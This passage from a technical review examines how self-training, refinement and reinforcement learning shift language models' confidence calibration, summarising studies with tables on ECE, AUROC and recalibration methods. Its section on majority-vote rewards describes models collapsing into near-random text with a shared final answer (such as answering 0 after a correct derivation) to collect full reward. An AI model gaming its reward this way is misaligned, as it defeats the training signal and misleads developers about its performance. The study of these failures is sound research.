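| Grader | Bad proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | Agreement on mark band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
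| Strict, shown three earlier attempts | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| Standard, shown a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

The strict grader agreed least with humans, but the system solved more problems with it than with the version that saw earlier attempts. Rejecting a good proof only adds another round, which may even improve the proof, whereas accepting a bad one ends the search. A deliberately underconfident grader can therefore be more useful in a loop than one that matches human marks more closely.

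### When to recalibrate during refinement

If refinement makes a model overconfident, a developer could recalibrate its confidence before refinement starts, after every round or only at the end. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested two small and now dated models, Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on all 57 subjects of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The models answered each question, then wrote feedback on their answers and revised them over several rounds. Confidence came from the models' token probabilities.

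Huang and colleagues report that ECE rose over the rounds and that the accuracy of high-confidence answers fell between the first and fifth rounds. The DeepSeek-trained model's ECE started higher than Llama-2's and remained high throughout. With the simplest prompts, however, Llama-2's accuracy also fell over the rounds. That would raise the ECE even if the model's confidence stayed the same, so a rising ECE alone doesn't prove that the model became more confident. Asking the models to reason in writing first tended to lower the ECE, especially for Llama-2.

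For recalibration, they used a small additional network that predicts a temperature for each task. The paper contradicts itself about when recalibration works best. According to the abstract, it is most effective after every round. In the introduction, results and conclusion, they instead favour recalibrating once, after the last round, which gave the lowest ECE. They also describe the ECE in the results section as relatively high when they recalibrated after every round. For Llama-2, recalibrating either before the loop or after every round gave a substantially higher ECE than not recalibrating.

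The detailed results are more credible than the one sentence in the abstract, and they have a plausible explanation. Each round of refinement produces new answers, and a temperature chosen for the old ones may not suit them. Huang and colleagues suggest that this shift can outweigh an early correction. The shift doesn't explain why recalibrating after every round did so much worse than recalibrating once at the end, since both procedures finish with a recalibration. For that difference, they tentatively suggest only that further refinement dilutes the effect. The experiment supports checking calibration on the final answers, but with two models and one benchmark, it can't establish a general rule about when to recalibrate.

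One benefit of recalibrating the DeepSeek-trained model's confidence before the loop was that its accuracy rose steadily, without the initial fall seen with refinement alone. The best schedule for accuracy may therefore differ from the best one for calibration.

### Reinforcement learning against a fixed judge

Reinforcement learning puts a fixed verifier under stronger selection, because training changes the answering model's weights to raise its scores. The model could therefore learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether this happens with the calibrated judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge is a separate model with 26 billion parameters, and the model being trained was Qwen3-1.7B, so this was not self-verification. The judge's probabilities were fitted on labelled answers from four other models, and the fit stayed fixed during training.

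Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems and recorded whether each of its 25,600 answers was correct. They then repeated the training with a second judge that used the same underlying model but took its score from ordinary next-token probabilities. Their own judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the second. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.956 and 0.943.

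Both judges were underconfident. Throughout training, the average score was 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy for FuturixAI's judge and 9 to 13 points below for the comparison judge. If Qwen had been learning to exploit the judge, scores should have risen relative to accuracy, but the gap stayed about the same. Optimising against a fixed verifier therefore doesn't always inflate its scores, at least over 100 steps.

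The better-calibrated judge did not clearly produce a better model. On the benchmark MATH500, Qwen's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with FuturixAI's judge and to 75.5% with the comparison judge, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on the true answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. Training uses a per-question baseline, so it does little harm if a judge is too cautious about all the answers to a question.

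The overconfidence mentioned earlier appeared in a second experiment, which used only the 1,758 problems that Qwen mostly failed before training. The judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. That gap is about equal to the judge's ECE of 0.11, so almost all of the calibration error must have been overconfidence. The AUROC was still 0.89. Exploitation is an unlikely cause here too, because the judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout training.

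Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the data they used to fit the probabilities, which came from problems of mixed difficulty and in which 36% of answers were correct. Base rates can explain why the same judge was underconfident in one experiment and overconfident in the other. Suppose the judge separates right from wrong answers equally well everywhere, and a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of being correct at the 36% base rate. By Bayes' rule, the same score should mean a probability of about 0.81 where 70% of answers are correct, and about 0.27 where 17% are. The judge would be too cautious on problems that Qwen usually solves and too confident on those it usually fails. Base rates can't be the whole explanation, since the lower AUROC shows that the judge was also somewhat worse at separating right from wrong answers on the hard problems.

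The experiments used one small model, one subject and a single training run for each reward. The judge was about 15 times the size of the model it was scoring, which may have made it hard to fool. A self-verifier lacks that advantage, and it may share the misconceptions that produced a wrong answer. The stable gap in the first experiment is weak evidence that a self-verifier's gap would stay stable under the same training. The overconfidence on hard problems is more likely to appear in self-verifiers too, because it can arise without exploitation or shared mistakes.

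## How training on its own answers changes a model's confidence

Training a model on its own answers changes both its answers and the weights that produce its confidence scores, so its confidence can shift even on questions it never trained on. By contrast, the calibration of a judge with fixed weights can change only when the answers it scores change.

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 questions, and that answer is right on 60 of them, so the model is calibrated. If it trains on answers sampled from its own probabilities, 60% of them are the top answer, and the target probability stays at 0.6. If it trains only on the top answer, the target rises to 1.0. That answer is still right on only 60 questions, so training pushes the model towards 40 percentage points of overconfidence.

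Both targets follow from the loss that language models minimise in training. If a share t of the training answers are the favourite and the model gives the favourite probability q, the average loss is

−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = t.

### Why exact samples have no average effect

Sumit and colleagues use a short proof to show that self-training doesn't have to make a model more confident. Training on an answer y moves the weights in the direction that raises log p(y), written ∇ log p(y). If the answers are exact samples from the model's own distribution p, the average of these moves is

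E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ_y p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are.

Suppose the example has only two possible answers, and let z be the favourite's logit minus the other's. Training on a sample of the favourite pushes z up by 0.4, and training on a sample of the other answer pushes it down by 0.6. The model samples the favourite 60% of the time, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Training on the favourite alone pushes z up every time, and the push shrinks to zero only as the favourite's probability approaches 1.

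The proof covers only the average first step from the current weights. Individual samples still move the model, and after one step on an answer, that answer is no longer a fresh sample from the updated model. In the extreme case, the model samples one answer to each question and trains on that answer until it is memorised. The model then assigns probability 1 to the favourite on 60 questions and to the other answer on 40. The favourite's average probability is still 0.6, but mean confidence rises to 1.0. Accuracy falls to 52%, because 36 of the 60 favourites and 16 of the 40 other answers are right.

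### Five rounds without feedback

In Sumit and colleagues' standard loop, Qwen3-1.7B trains on all of its answers to 3,000 factual questions, so the training gives it no information about which answers are right. In each of the five rounds, the model writes one short answer to each question and trains on it twice. The researchers ran the loop three times with different random seeds and tested every model on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

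The starting model's mean confidence was already 96.3% and had little room to rise, so the researchers first calibrated the model with a temperature and kept that temperature for the later rounds.

| Measure | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Calibration drift | 0 | +0.049 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

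The change in AUROC was within the noise, while the drift in confidence was clear in all three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The model answered about as well as before but was roughly five points too confident.

The model's ranking got worse among the answers it was most confident about. In the most confident fifth, which contains 120 questions, the average number of mistakes rose from 16 to 24. Average precision, which gives extra weight to the highest-ranked answers, fell by 0.029 to 0.050 across the runs, more than chance would explain in each. AUROC barely changed because it counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally. A developer who returns or trains on only the top-scoring answers would be more affected by the loss than the AUROC suggests.

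### Repeated answers and truncated samples

The standard loop breaks the proof's conditions in two ways. It trains on each sampled answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer. It also uses *top-p sampling*, which drops the least likely tokens and samples from the rest. With the cutoff at 0.95, a token with at least 95% of the probability is always chosen. This happened at 73% of steps in the starting model and at 90% after five rounds, so dropping tokens has a stronger effect as the model becomes more confident.

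Sumit and colleagues measured the sharpening by tracking the model's average *entropy* on the answers it generated. Entropy is high when probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. In the standard loop, average entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. They then removed each departure, one at a time.

| Training loop | Runs | Entropy kept per round | Calibration drift |
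|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 79.5% | +0.049 |
| No truncation | 1 | 85.6% | +0.026 |
| Random half of the answers, used twice | 3 | 88.1% | −0.003 |
| Each answer used once | 3 | 94.4% | −0.017 |
| Each answer used once, no truncation | 1 | 100.3% | −0.073 |

Entropy stayed flat when both repetition and truncation were removed, as the proof predicts. Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to repetition and the rest to truncation, but their control weakens this ranking. Using each answer once preserved 14.9 more points of entropy and also halved the number of training steps. The loop that used half the answers twice had equally few steps and kept 88.1% of its entropy, so fewer steps may explain 8.6 of those points. That leaves 6.3 points for repetition itself, about the same as the 6.1 points gained by removing truncation.

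Although entropy on generated answers stayed flat, the model ended up underconfident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice test. Sumit and colleagues suggest that two effects compete: training on tokens the model already expects makes it more confident, while shifting weight to tokens it is unsure of makes it less confident. This explanation fits all their results, but they didn't test it separately, and they ran the loop with flat entropy only once.

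### Remedies for confidence and for ranking

Sumit and colleagues also tried changes other researchers had proposed, mostly to prevent *model collapse*, in which repeated training on generated text narrows a model's output and eventually harms its performance. *Truncated cross-entropy* skips tokens the model already predicts with probability above 0.9. An *entropy bonus* rewards spread-out probabilities. *Focal loss* reduces the weight of each token as its probability rises. Each result below is an average of three runs.

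| Change to the loop | AUROC | Calibration drift | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.800 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.831 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.831 |
| Each answer used once | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.844 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.908 |
| Two untruncated samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.883 |
| Half of the answers replaced by reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.881 |

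The first three changes kept the model close to calibrated, but their gains in AUROC could be due to chance. Focal loss and two samples per question improved ranking but made the model underconfident. Mixing in reference answers, a standard defence against collapse, caused the largest drift. None of the changes did well on both calibration and ranking, although adjusting the temperature afterwards removes most of the underconfidence caused by focal loss. Focal loss may help simply by making the model train less, since its AUROC was not reliably higher than that of the loop trained on half the answers.

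The experiment closest to self-verification trained a model in a loop that kept only the half of its answers in which it was most confident. The drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 when the loop kept a random half and trained for the same number of steps. Other researchers have proved that a similar filter can prevent collapse when a fixed model scores the answers, so a remedy for collapse may worsen overconfidence. But the experiment was a single run with one selection rule, and Sumit and colleagues call it a warning rather than a result.

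The study compared remedies on one small model and one test, found modest effects, and did not correct its significance tests for the number of comparisons. It was also designed to test a different idea, that calibration would worsen before accuracy, and the results supported that idea in only one of three runs. The distinction between overall confidence and ranking came from analyzing the data afterward.

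Sumit and colleagues measured the probability of an answer letter and never asked the model whether its answer was correct, which is the most important limit on applying their results to self-verifiers. The letter probability and a self-verification score come from the same weights but from different prompts, so a drift in one doesn't guarantee a drift in the other.

### Training only on correct solutions

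Most self-training loops filter or reward answers. If answer y has weight w(y), the average move becomes

E[w(y) ∇ log p(y)] = Σ_y w(y) ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) w(y),

with the weights w held fixed during the step. This is zero if every answer has the same weight. Otherwise, training raises the average weight of the model's answers. If w marks correct answers, training raises accuracy. If w is the model's own confidence, training raises the answers' average confidence, whether or not more of them are correct.

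STaR, which repeatedly trains a model on its own solutions that match an answer key, is of the first kind. Yeom and colleagues compared it with their own method, EPICAR, which also trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each solution, right or wrong, is correct. The table shows six models before training and after three rounds of each method, with confidence taken from the same yes/no question.

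| Model | ECE: before, STaR, EPICAR | AUROC: before, STaR, EPICAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841, 0.838, 0.871 | 0.525, 0.491, 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376, 0.382, 0.108 | 0.555, 0.562, 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496, 0.494, 0.415 | 0.544, 0.570, 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101, 0.124, 0.297 | 0.408, 0.430, 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093, 0.273, 0.137 | 0.676, 0.765, 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196, 0.179, 0.131 | 0.727, 0.710, 0.797 |

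In Yeom and colleagues' results, STaR badly damaged calibration only in Qwen-3-4B, the case described earlier. It changed the ECE of the other five models by at most 0.023. It also improved the AUROC of four of the six models, so it didn't weaken most models' ability to judge their own work. Yeom and colleagues nevertheless argue that training only on successes consistently damages calibration, because the model never sees a wrong solution labelled as wrong.

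ECE alone doesn't show whether Qwen-3-4B became overconfident, but its results on GSM8K, a set of easier grade-school problems, provide some evidence. The same training lowered its ECE there from 0.364 to 0.099. The original model answered 85% of those problems correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of the original ECE, and the rest must have been underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both results, since it would correct underconfidence on easy problems and create overconfidence on hard ones.

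EPICAR improved AUROC in all six models but ECE in only three. On GSM8K, it raised the ECE of Qwen-3-8B from 0.215 to 0.364. That model answered 89% of the problems correctly, so most of the error was underconfidence. A likelier cause than the one Yeom and colleagues suggest is a mismatch between training and testing. The labels describe an earlier model's solutions to problems in the training set, while the test uses a later model's solutions to new problems. Yeom and colleagues suggest that their training teaches the model to separate right answers from wrong ones without directly teaching it accurate probabilities. Their explanation can't be complete, because the loss on "yes" and "no" labels has the same form as in the opening example and is lowest when the probability of "yes" equals the share of correct solutions.

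This is more direct evidence about self-verification than the study by Sumit and colleagues, but it compares the original models only with those from the third round, so it can't show whether confidence rose steadily, jumped in one round or had already begun to fall.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains a model's reasoning only on correct answers, but trains its stated confidence on both correct and incorrect ones. This happens before reinforcement learning because rewards can only adjust confidence values that the model outputs, so a model that almost never outputs 30% has little chance to learn when 30% is right.

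Reinforcement learning can increase overconfidence even when the rewards come from an answer key. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on a 2024 olympiad qualifying exam. The model's mean confidence, taken from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its ECE, counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though accuracy improved. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in small models rewarded only for correctness, and less when the rewards were designed to discourage overconfidence.

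This reward favours giving no probability to wrong answers. It allows a model to put all its probability on a single solution but doesn't require it to, although Ma and colleagues claim to prove that it does. If a problem has two correct solutions, a model that writes each half the time also gets the highest possible reward. The model's certainty that its answers are right is justified on problems it has learned to solve, but Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty carries over to similar problems where the answer may be wrong.

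### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Without an answer key, training can still reward answers to which the model assigns high probability. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to earlier work on classifiers, including a 2004 method that minimised entropy and a 2013 method, *pseudo-labelling*, that used confident predictions as labels. The best-known weakness of pseudo-labelling is *confirmation bias*. A model that trains on its own wrong label becomes more confident in it, which makes the same label more likely in the next round. Eric Arazo and colleagues described this problem in a 2020 paper on training with partly labelled data.

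Majority voting applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The model's accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about twice its level before training. With two of the three training sets, this peak matched the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers.

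On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its 32 solutions always agreed, so it earned the full reward, as a model that solved every problem would.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with the same kind of reward. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned full reward because every sample gave the same answer.

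A calibration problem can begin long before such a collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. The same thing happens in the opening example, except that a developer chooses the answer. A verifier that scored answers by how often they recur would then report near certainty on every question, even when that answer is wrong.

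A study by He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in accuracy across methods that reward agreement, low entropy or high probability. These methods strengthen preferences the model already has, so they help if its confident answers tend to be right at the start. The study reports that this starting point affects when accuracy collapses more than the details of the method do. Models trained on small datasets were an exception, avoiding collapse even when the answers they initially favoured were all wrong.

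Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse:

- stopping early, using true answers to 1% of the problems to find the peak
- taking majority votes from the original model once and keeping those labels fixed
- training only on the easiest third of the problems

The second method made training more stable and gave similar accuracy, probably because the model's growing tendency to agree could no longer change the labels. Fixed labels can still be wrong, so fixing them removes one source of rising confidence but doesn't keep the target at 0.6.

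### When wrong labels cancel out

Training on majority votes can work even though it can reinforce mistakes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, suggest that this is because each training step combines the updates from a whole batch of questions. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because their effects largely cancel.

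To test this, they compared the average update from various rewards with the update from true labels, using the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Source of wrong rewards | Share wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
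| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Errors that follow response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Errors that follow response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

In the last two rows, the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones were reversed. These errors were as common as the random ones, at 20.4%, but they all taught the model to prefer short answers. The direction of learning depends more on whether errors follow a pattern than on how frequent they are.

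There is a good argument that training on majority votes can improve accuracy, at least early on, but it gives less reason to trust the model's confidence. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with majority votes and once with true labels. If we treat the majority-vote reward as a verifier's score, with 1 for an answer that agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise, the signed calibration gap is the average reward minus accuracy. This gap grew from 9 to 15 points with majority votes but stayed at 9 to 10 points with true labels.

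Both models started from the same weights and saw the same problems, so the votes probably caused the difference between them. This may be because the push towards agreement is common to all questions and doesn't cancel out as other errors do. Consistent with this, the errors at different training steps had a small positive cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards. By the end of training, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on 500 separate problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true labels.

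Wilson and colleagues recommend training on labels from the current model, because they found that labels from the original model gave much less of the useful update despite being nearly as accurate. Shafayat and colleagues instead found fixed labels safer. The length of training may explain the difference, since Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps, too few to show the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw after hundreds.

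### Mistakes that the verifier shares

A self-verifier is especially likely to make systematic mistakes, because the same weights write and check the answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 20 contain slips that the verifier can detect, and 20 rest on a misconception that also affects the check. The verifier gives the 20 answers with slips a score of 0 and the other 80 a score of 0.75. The verifier is calibrated, since 60 of those 80 answers are correct, and its AUROC is 0.75.

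The model trains on only the 80 high-scoring answers and stops making slips, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%. In the next round the filter accepts every answer, so accuracy stops improving. The only mistakes left are ones the verifier can't detect. Its AUROC has therefore fallen to 0.50, even though it scores answers the same way as before.

| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
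|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| After training on accepted answers | 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After also training on its own verdicts | 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Filtering alone leaves this verifier calibrated. The model becomes overconfident in the last row, where it also learns to verify from its own verdicts, with every accepted answer labelled "correct". This raises the target for its score from 0.75 to 1.0 and the signed calibration gap to 25 points. In practice, training on answers alone can also shift the verifier's scores, because answering and verifying use the same weights.

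Yeom and colleagues scored answers by how many samples agreed with them, a measure that should become more informative with more samples. For Llama-3-8B trained with STaR, however, the score's AUROC fell from 0.790 with five samples to 0.739 with thirty. They suggest that training on successes had made the model's mistakes more alike, so that more samples agreed on the same wrong answer. But the AUROC also fell for the model without STaR training, from 0.747 to 0.718, so the training can explain only part of the decline.

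He and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving with rewards based on self-verification, without the collapse they saw with rewards based on confidence or agreement. They attribute this to tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and describe the evidence as preliminary. In the example above, such a reward is useful only while the model still makes mistakes that its check can detect.

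## Whether a good ranking can be recalibrated afterwards

If a verifier's scores are too high but in the right order, the fault looks easy to repair. A developer checks some answers scored 0.95, finds that 60% of them are correct, and reports 0.60 from then on. Fitting such a map from scores to probabilities after training is *recalibration*. On this view, the overconfidence that self-training causes is harmless as long as the ranking survives. The argument has four premises:

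1. The order of the scores holds the information about which answers are correct.
2. An increasing map can turn that order into probabilities.
3. A few labelled answers are enough to fit the map.
4. The map stays valid, or is cheap to refit.

All four can hold for a fixed verifier on a stable mix of questions. Self-training puts each of them under strain.

### Three ways to fit the map

*Temperature scaling* picks the temperature that makes the labelled outcomes most probable. For a true/false check, let Δ again be the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". The developer chooses T to minimise the average of

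−y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s), with s = σ(Δ/T),

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and σ is the logistic function. *Platt scaling* uses s = σ(aΔ + b) instead, so it can shift the scores as well as stretch them.

The shift matters for the inflated verifier in the 100-answer example, which gave a confidence of 0.99 to answers that were 80% correct and 0.70 to answers that were 20% correct.

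| Map | New scores for the two groups | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 and 0.70 | 0.345 |
| Best temperature (about 4.5) | 0.74 and 0.55 | 0.206 |
| Platt scaling (a = 0.74, b = −2.01) | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 |

Temperature scaling cannot bring 0.70 below 0.5, because dividing Δ by a positive number never changes its sign. Platt scaling fits perfectly here only because it has two parameters and there are two scores to fit.

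*Isotonic regression* assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scored group is more accurate than the higher-scored one. Each group's accuracy becomes its new score. Suppose six answers, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right and right. The second, third and fourth merge into a group with an accuracy of 1/3, so the new scores are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. The method can fit any increasing curve, but with so few labels it assigns a score of 1, or certainty, based on only two correct answers. It also creates ties, which can change the AUROC slightly.

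### What the order can hold

Confidence scores can rank answers well even when they look almost identical. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) sorted Qwen3-4B's answers to yes/no reading questions into ten equal groups by confidence. Average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, yet accuracy across those nine rose from 65% to almost 100%. The tiny differences between scores therefore carried a lot of information about accuracy, and an increasing function could spread the scores out.

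Recalibrating a good ranking works only if the developer keeps the differences between its scores. Sumit and colleagues found that 283 of Qwen3-1.7B's 600 answers had a confidence of at least 0.999999. Many would have tied if stored as ordinary probabilities, so the researchers stored exact log-probabilities, which had no ties. If a verifier writes "95" for most of its answers, storing those scores more precisely can't separate them.

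Recalibration can't add information that the ranking lacks. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, it can reduce the reliability term but can't raise resolution. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Llama 3.2-3B answered 57.6% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.510, barely above chance. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.170 to 0.047 by moving every score into the range from 0.44 to 0.56. Platt scaling cut it to 0.021 with scores between 0.56 and 0.61, so it gave every answer a confidence close to the average accuracy.

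Hedna and colleagues object that these methods destroy information, but the original scores contained almost none, since their AUROC of 0.510 was close to chance. When they applied temperature scaling to a version of P(True) with an AUROC of 0.694, the scores still ranged from 0.14 to 0.86, and the ECE was 0.029.

Self-training can damage the ranking itself, as it did among the most confident answers in Sumit and colleagues' standard loop. Recalibration could correctly label those answers as 80% reliable, but it couldn't restore a group that was 87% reliable.

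### One map for different kinds of question

If accuracy rises with the score, the ideal map is g(s) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s), which replaces each score with the accuracy of the answers that received it. The new scores are calibrated by construction, but only over the mix of questions used to define the map.

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of arithmetic and trivia questions. It scores its arithmetic answers 0.9 and its trivia answers 0.5, which matches its accuracy in each subject. Self-training then raises the trivia scores to 0.9 without changing any answers. Refitting the recalibration map to these scores turns 0.9 into 0.7, the model's accuracy across both subjects. The new score is calibrated overall, but it is 20 points too low for arithmetic and 20 points too high for trivia. No map that uses only the score can correct both errors, because answers from both subjects now have the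 same score. Within-question ranking wouldn't reveal the problem, because it only compares answers to the same question.

A developer can fit one map per subject. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. This handles shifts that follow known categories, but each category needs its own calibration questions. Shifts that differ from one question to the next remain, because a new question has no labelled answers from which to fit a map.

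### How many labels a map needs

The third premise can fail even for a temperature, which is a single number, because there must be enough labels to measure accuracy precisely enough to detect the drift. With 100 labelled answers and a true accuracy of 60%, chance can easily move the measured accuracy by 10 percentage points in either direction, while the drift in the standard loop of Sumit and colleagues was only about five points. With 1,000 labels, the margin shrinks to about three points, which is precise enough for the average but not for separate maps by subject.

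Labels are also hardest to get where self-verifiers are most useful, since a developer who could easily mark thousands of a model's answers would have less need for the model to mark them. Luo and colleagues note that labelling answers in advanced mathematics or medical diagnosis takes expertise and time, and that temperature scaling performs poorly with few labels. Labels from easier problems are a risky substitute. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge's probabilities on problems of mixed difficulty, and it became overconfident on hard problems.

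### Refreshing an old temperature without labels

Sumit and colleagues tested how quickly a recalibration map becomes inaccurate as a model trains. They fitted a temperature to the starting model and reused it after five rounds of training. They also refitted it on labels and tried a label-free alternative called *entropy matching*. The table gives the ECE for each method. The 8B rows are for a larger model and list each run separately.

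| Training | Original temperature | Entropy matching | Refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard loop | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8B, standard loop | 0.086, 0.088 | 0.080, 0.073 | 0.084, 0.070 |
| 8B, reference answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

In the standard loop at 1.7B, keeping the old temperature barely increased ECE, even though confidence had drifted by five points. Even the best single temperature fitted these scores imperfectly, and the remaining error masked the effect of the drift. The old temperature failed badly where the remedies had made the model underconfident.

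Entropy matching chooses the new temperature T so that average entropy returns to its level in the calibrated starting model:

(1/n) Σᵢ H(softmax(zᵢ/T)) = h₀,

where zᵢ holds the current model's logits for question i, H is the entropy of the resulting probabilities, and h₀ is the starting model's average entropy on the same questions. Sumit and colleagues needed labels once, to calibrate the starting model, and none afterwards.

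Entropy matching came within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting on labels for every protocol except *label smoothing*, a training method that moves some of the target probability from the right token to all the others. With label smoothing, entropy matching gave an ECE of 0.102 and refitting on labels gave 0.081, perhaps because smoothing changes the shape of the probabilities as well as their sharpness. The largest improvement, from 0.247 to 0.057 at 8B, came from a single run in which the model trained only on the datasets' reference answers, so it provides little evidence about self-training.

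Entropy matching also helped with focal loss, which had improved ranking but caused underconfidence. With entropy matching, focal loss had about the same ECE as the standard loop and a higher AUROC (0.750 against 0.699). This is the best evidence for choosing a training method for its ranking and recalibrating the confidence afterwards.

However, entropy matching restores the model's original uncertainty, which is right only if accuracy hasn't changed. The 1.7B experiments didn't test this condition, because accuracy stayed close to its starting value of 57%. Successful self-training is supposed to raise accuracy. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, a model returned to its original uncertainty will be roughly 15 points underconfident. If the loop collapses and accuracy falls to 40%, the same method will leave the model roughly 20 points overconfident, and entropy alone isn't enough to tell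 which has happened.

Luo and colleagues prove a version of this for a related method, which fits a temperature to make a fine-tuned model's probabilities resemble those of the pre-trained model it came from. Suppose the pre-trained model is perfectly calibrated and the fine-tuned model copies its confidence exactly. Suppose also that the two give different answers to 20% of questions, and that on those questions the pre-trained model is right 30% of the time and the fine-tuned model 50%. The fine-tuned model's mean confidence will then be 4 points below its accuracy (20% of the 20-point difference).

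Disagreements between the two models also distort the temperature. If a question has two options and the original model gives the new model's choice a probability of 0.3, the best fit is an infinite temperature, because no temperature can lower the new model's confidence in its own choice below 0.5. Luo and colleagues therefore use only questions on which both models choose the same answer, where they are necessarily right or wrong together. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU, this reduced average ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% they got with labels.

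The method still depends on the original model being well calibrated. Zollo and colleagues report that confidence derived from a base model was poorly calibrated on their reasoning tasks. In a self-training loop, the original model would be the one before the first round, so its calibration would also have to be checked against trusted answers.

### Agreement in place of labels

Zollo and colleagues use agreement between a model's answers as a substitute for correctness. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the outcome B is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Let S be the chance that a fresh answer would match the original one. A single comparison reveals very little about S for one question, but averaging over many questions with similar scores solves this:

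E[B | U] = E[S | U],

where U is the score of the original answer. Isotonic regression on the outcomes B therefore gives a map from scores to expected agreement. After fitting it, the model needs to write only one answer per question.

They tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. The map reduced the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 but left the AUROC at about 0.65. A supervised version that also learned a new score from correctness labels had an ECE of 0.051 and an AUROC of 0.732. Agreement therefore calibrated confidence nearly as well as labels did, and it required only two answers per calibration question.

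The map did worse when the questions changed. When it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and applied to another, its average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the raw token probabilities with no map. A score that Zollo and colleagues trained to predict agreement from the models' internal activity transferred better, with an ECE of 0.095.

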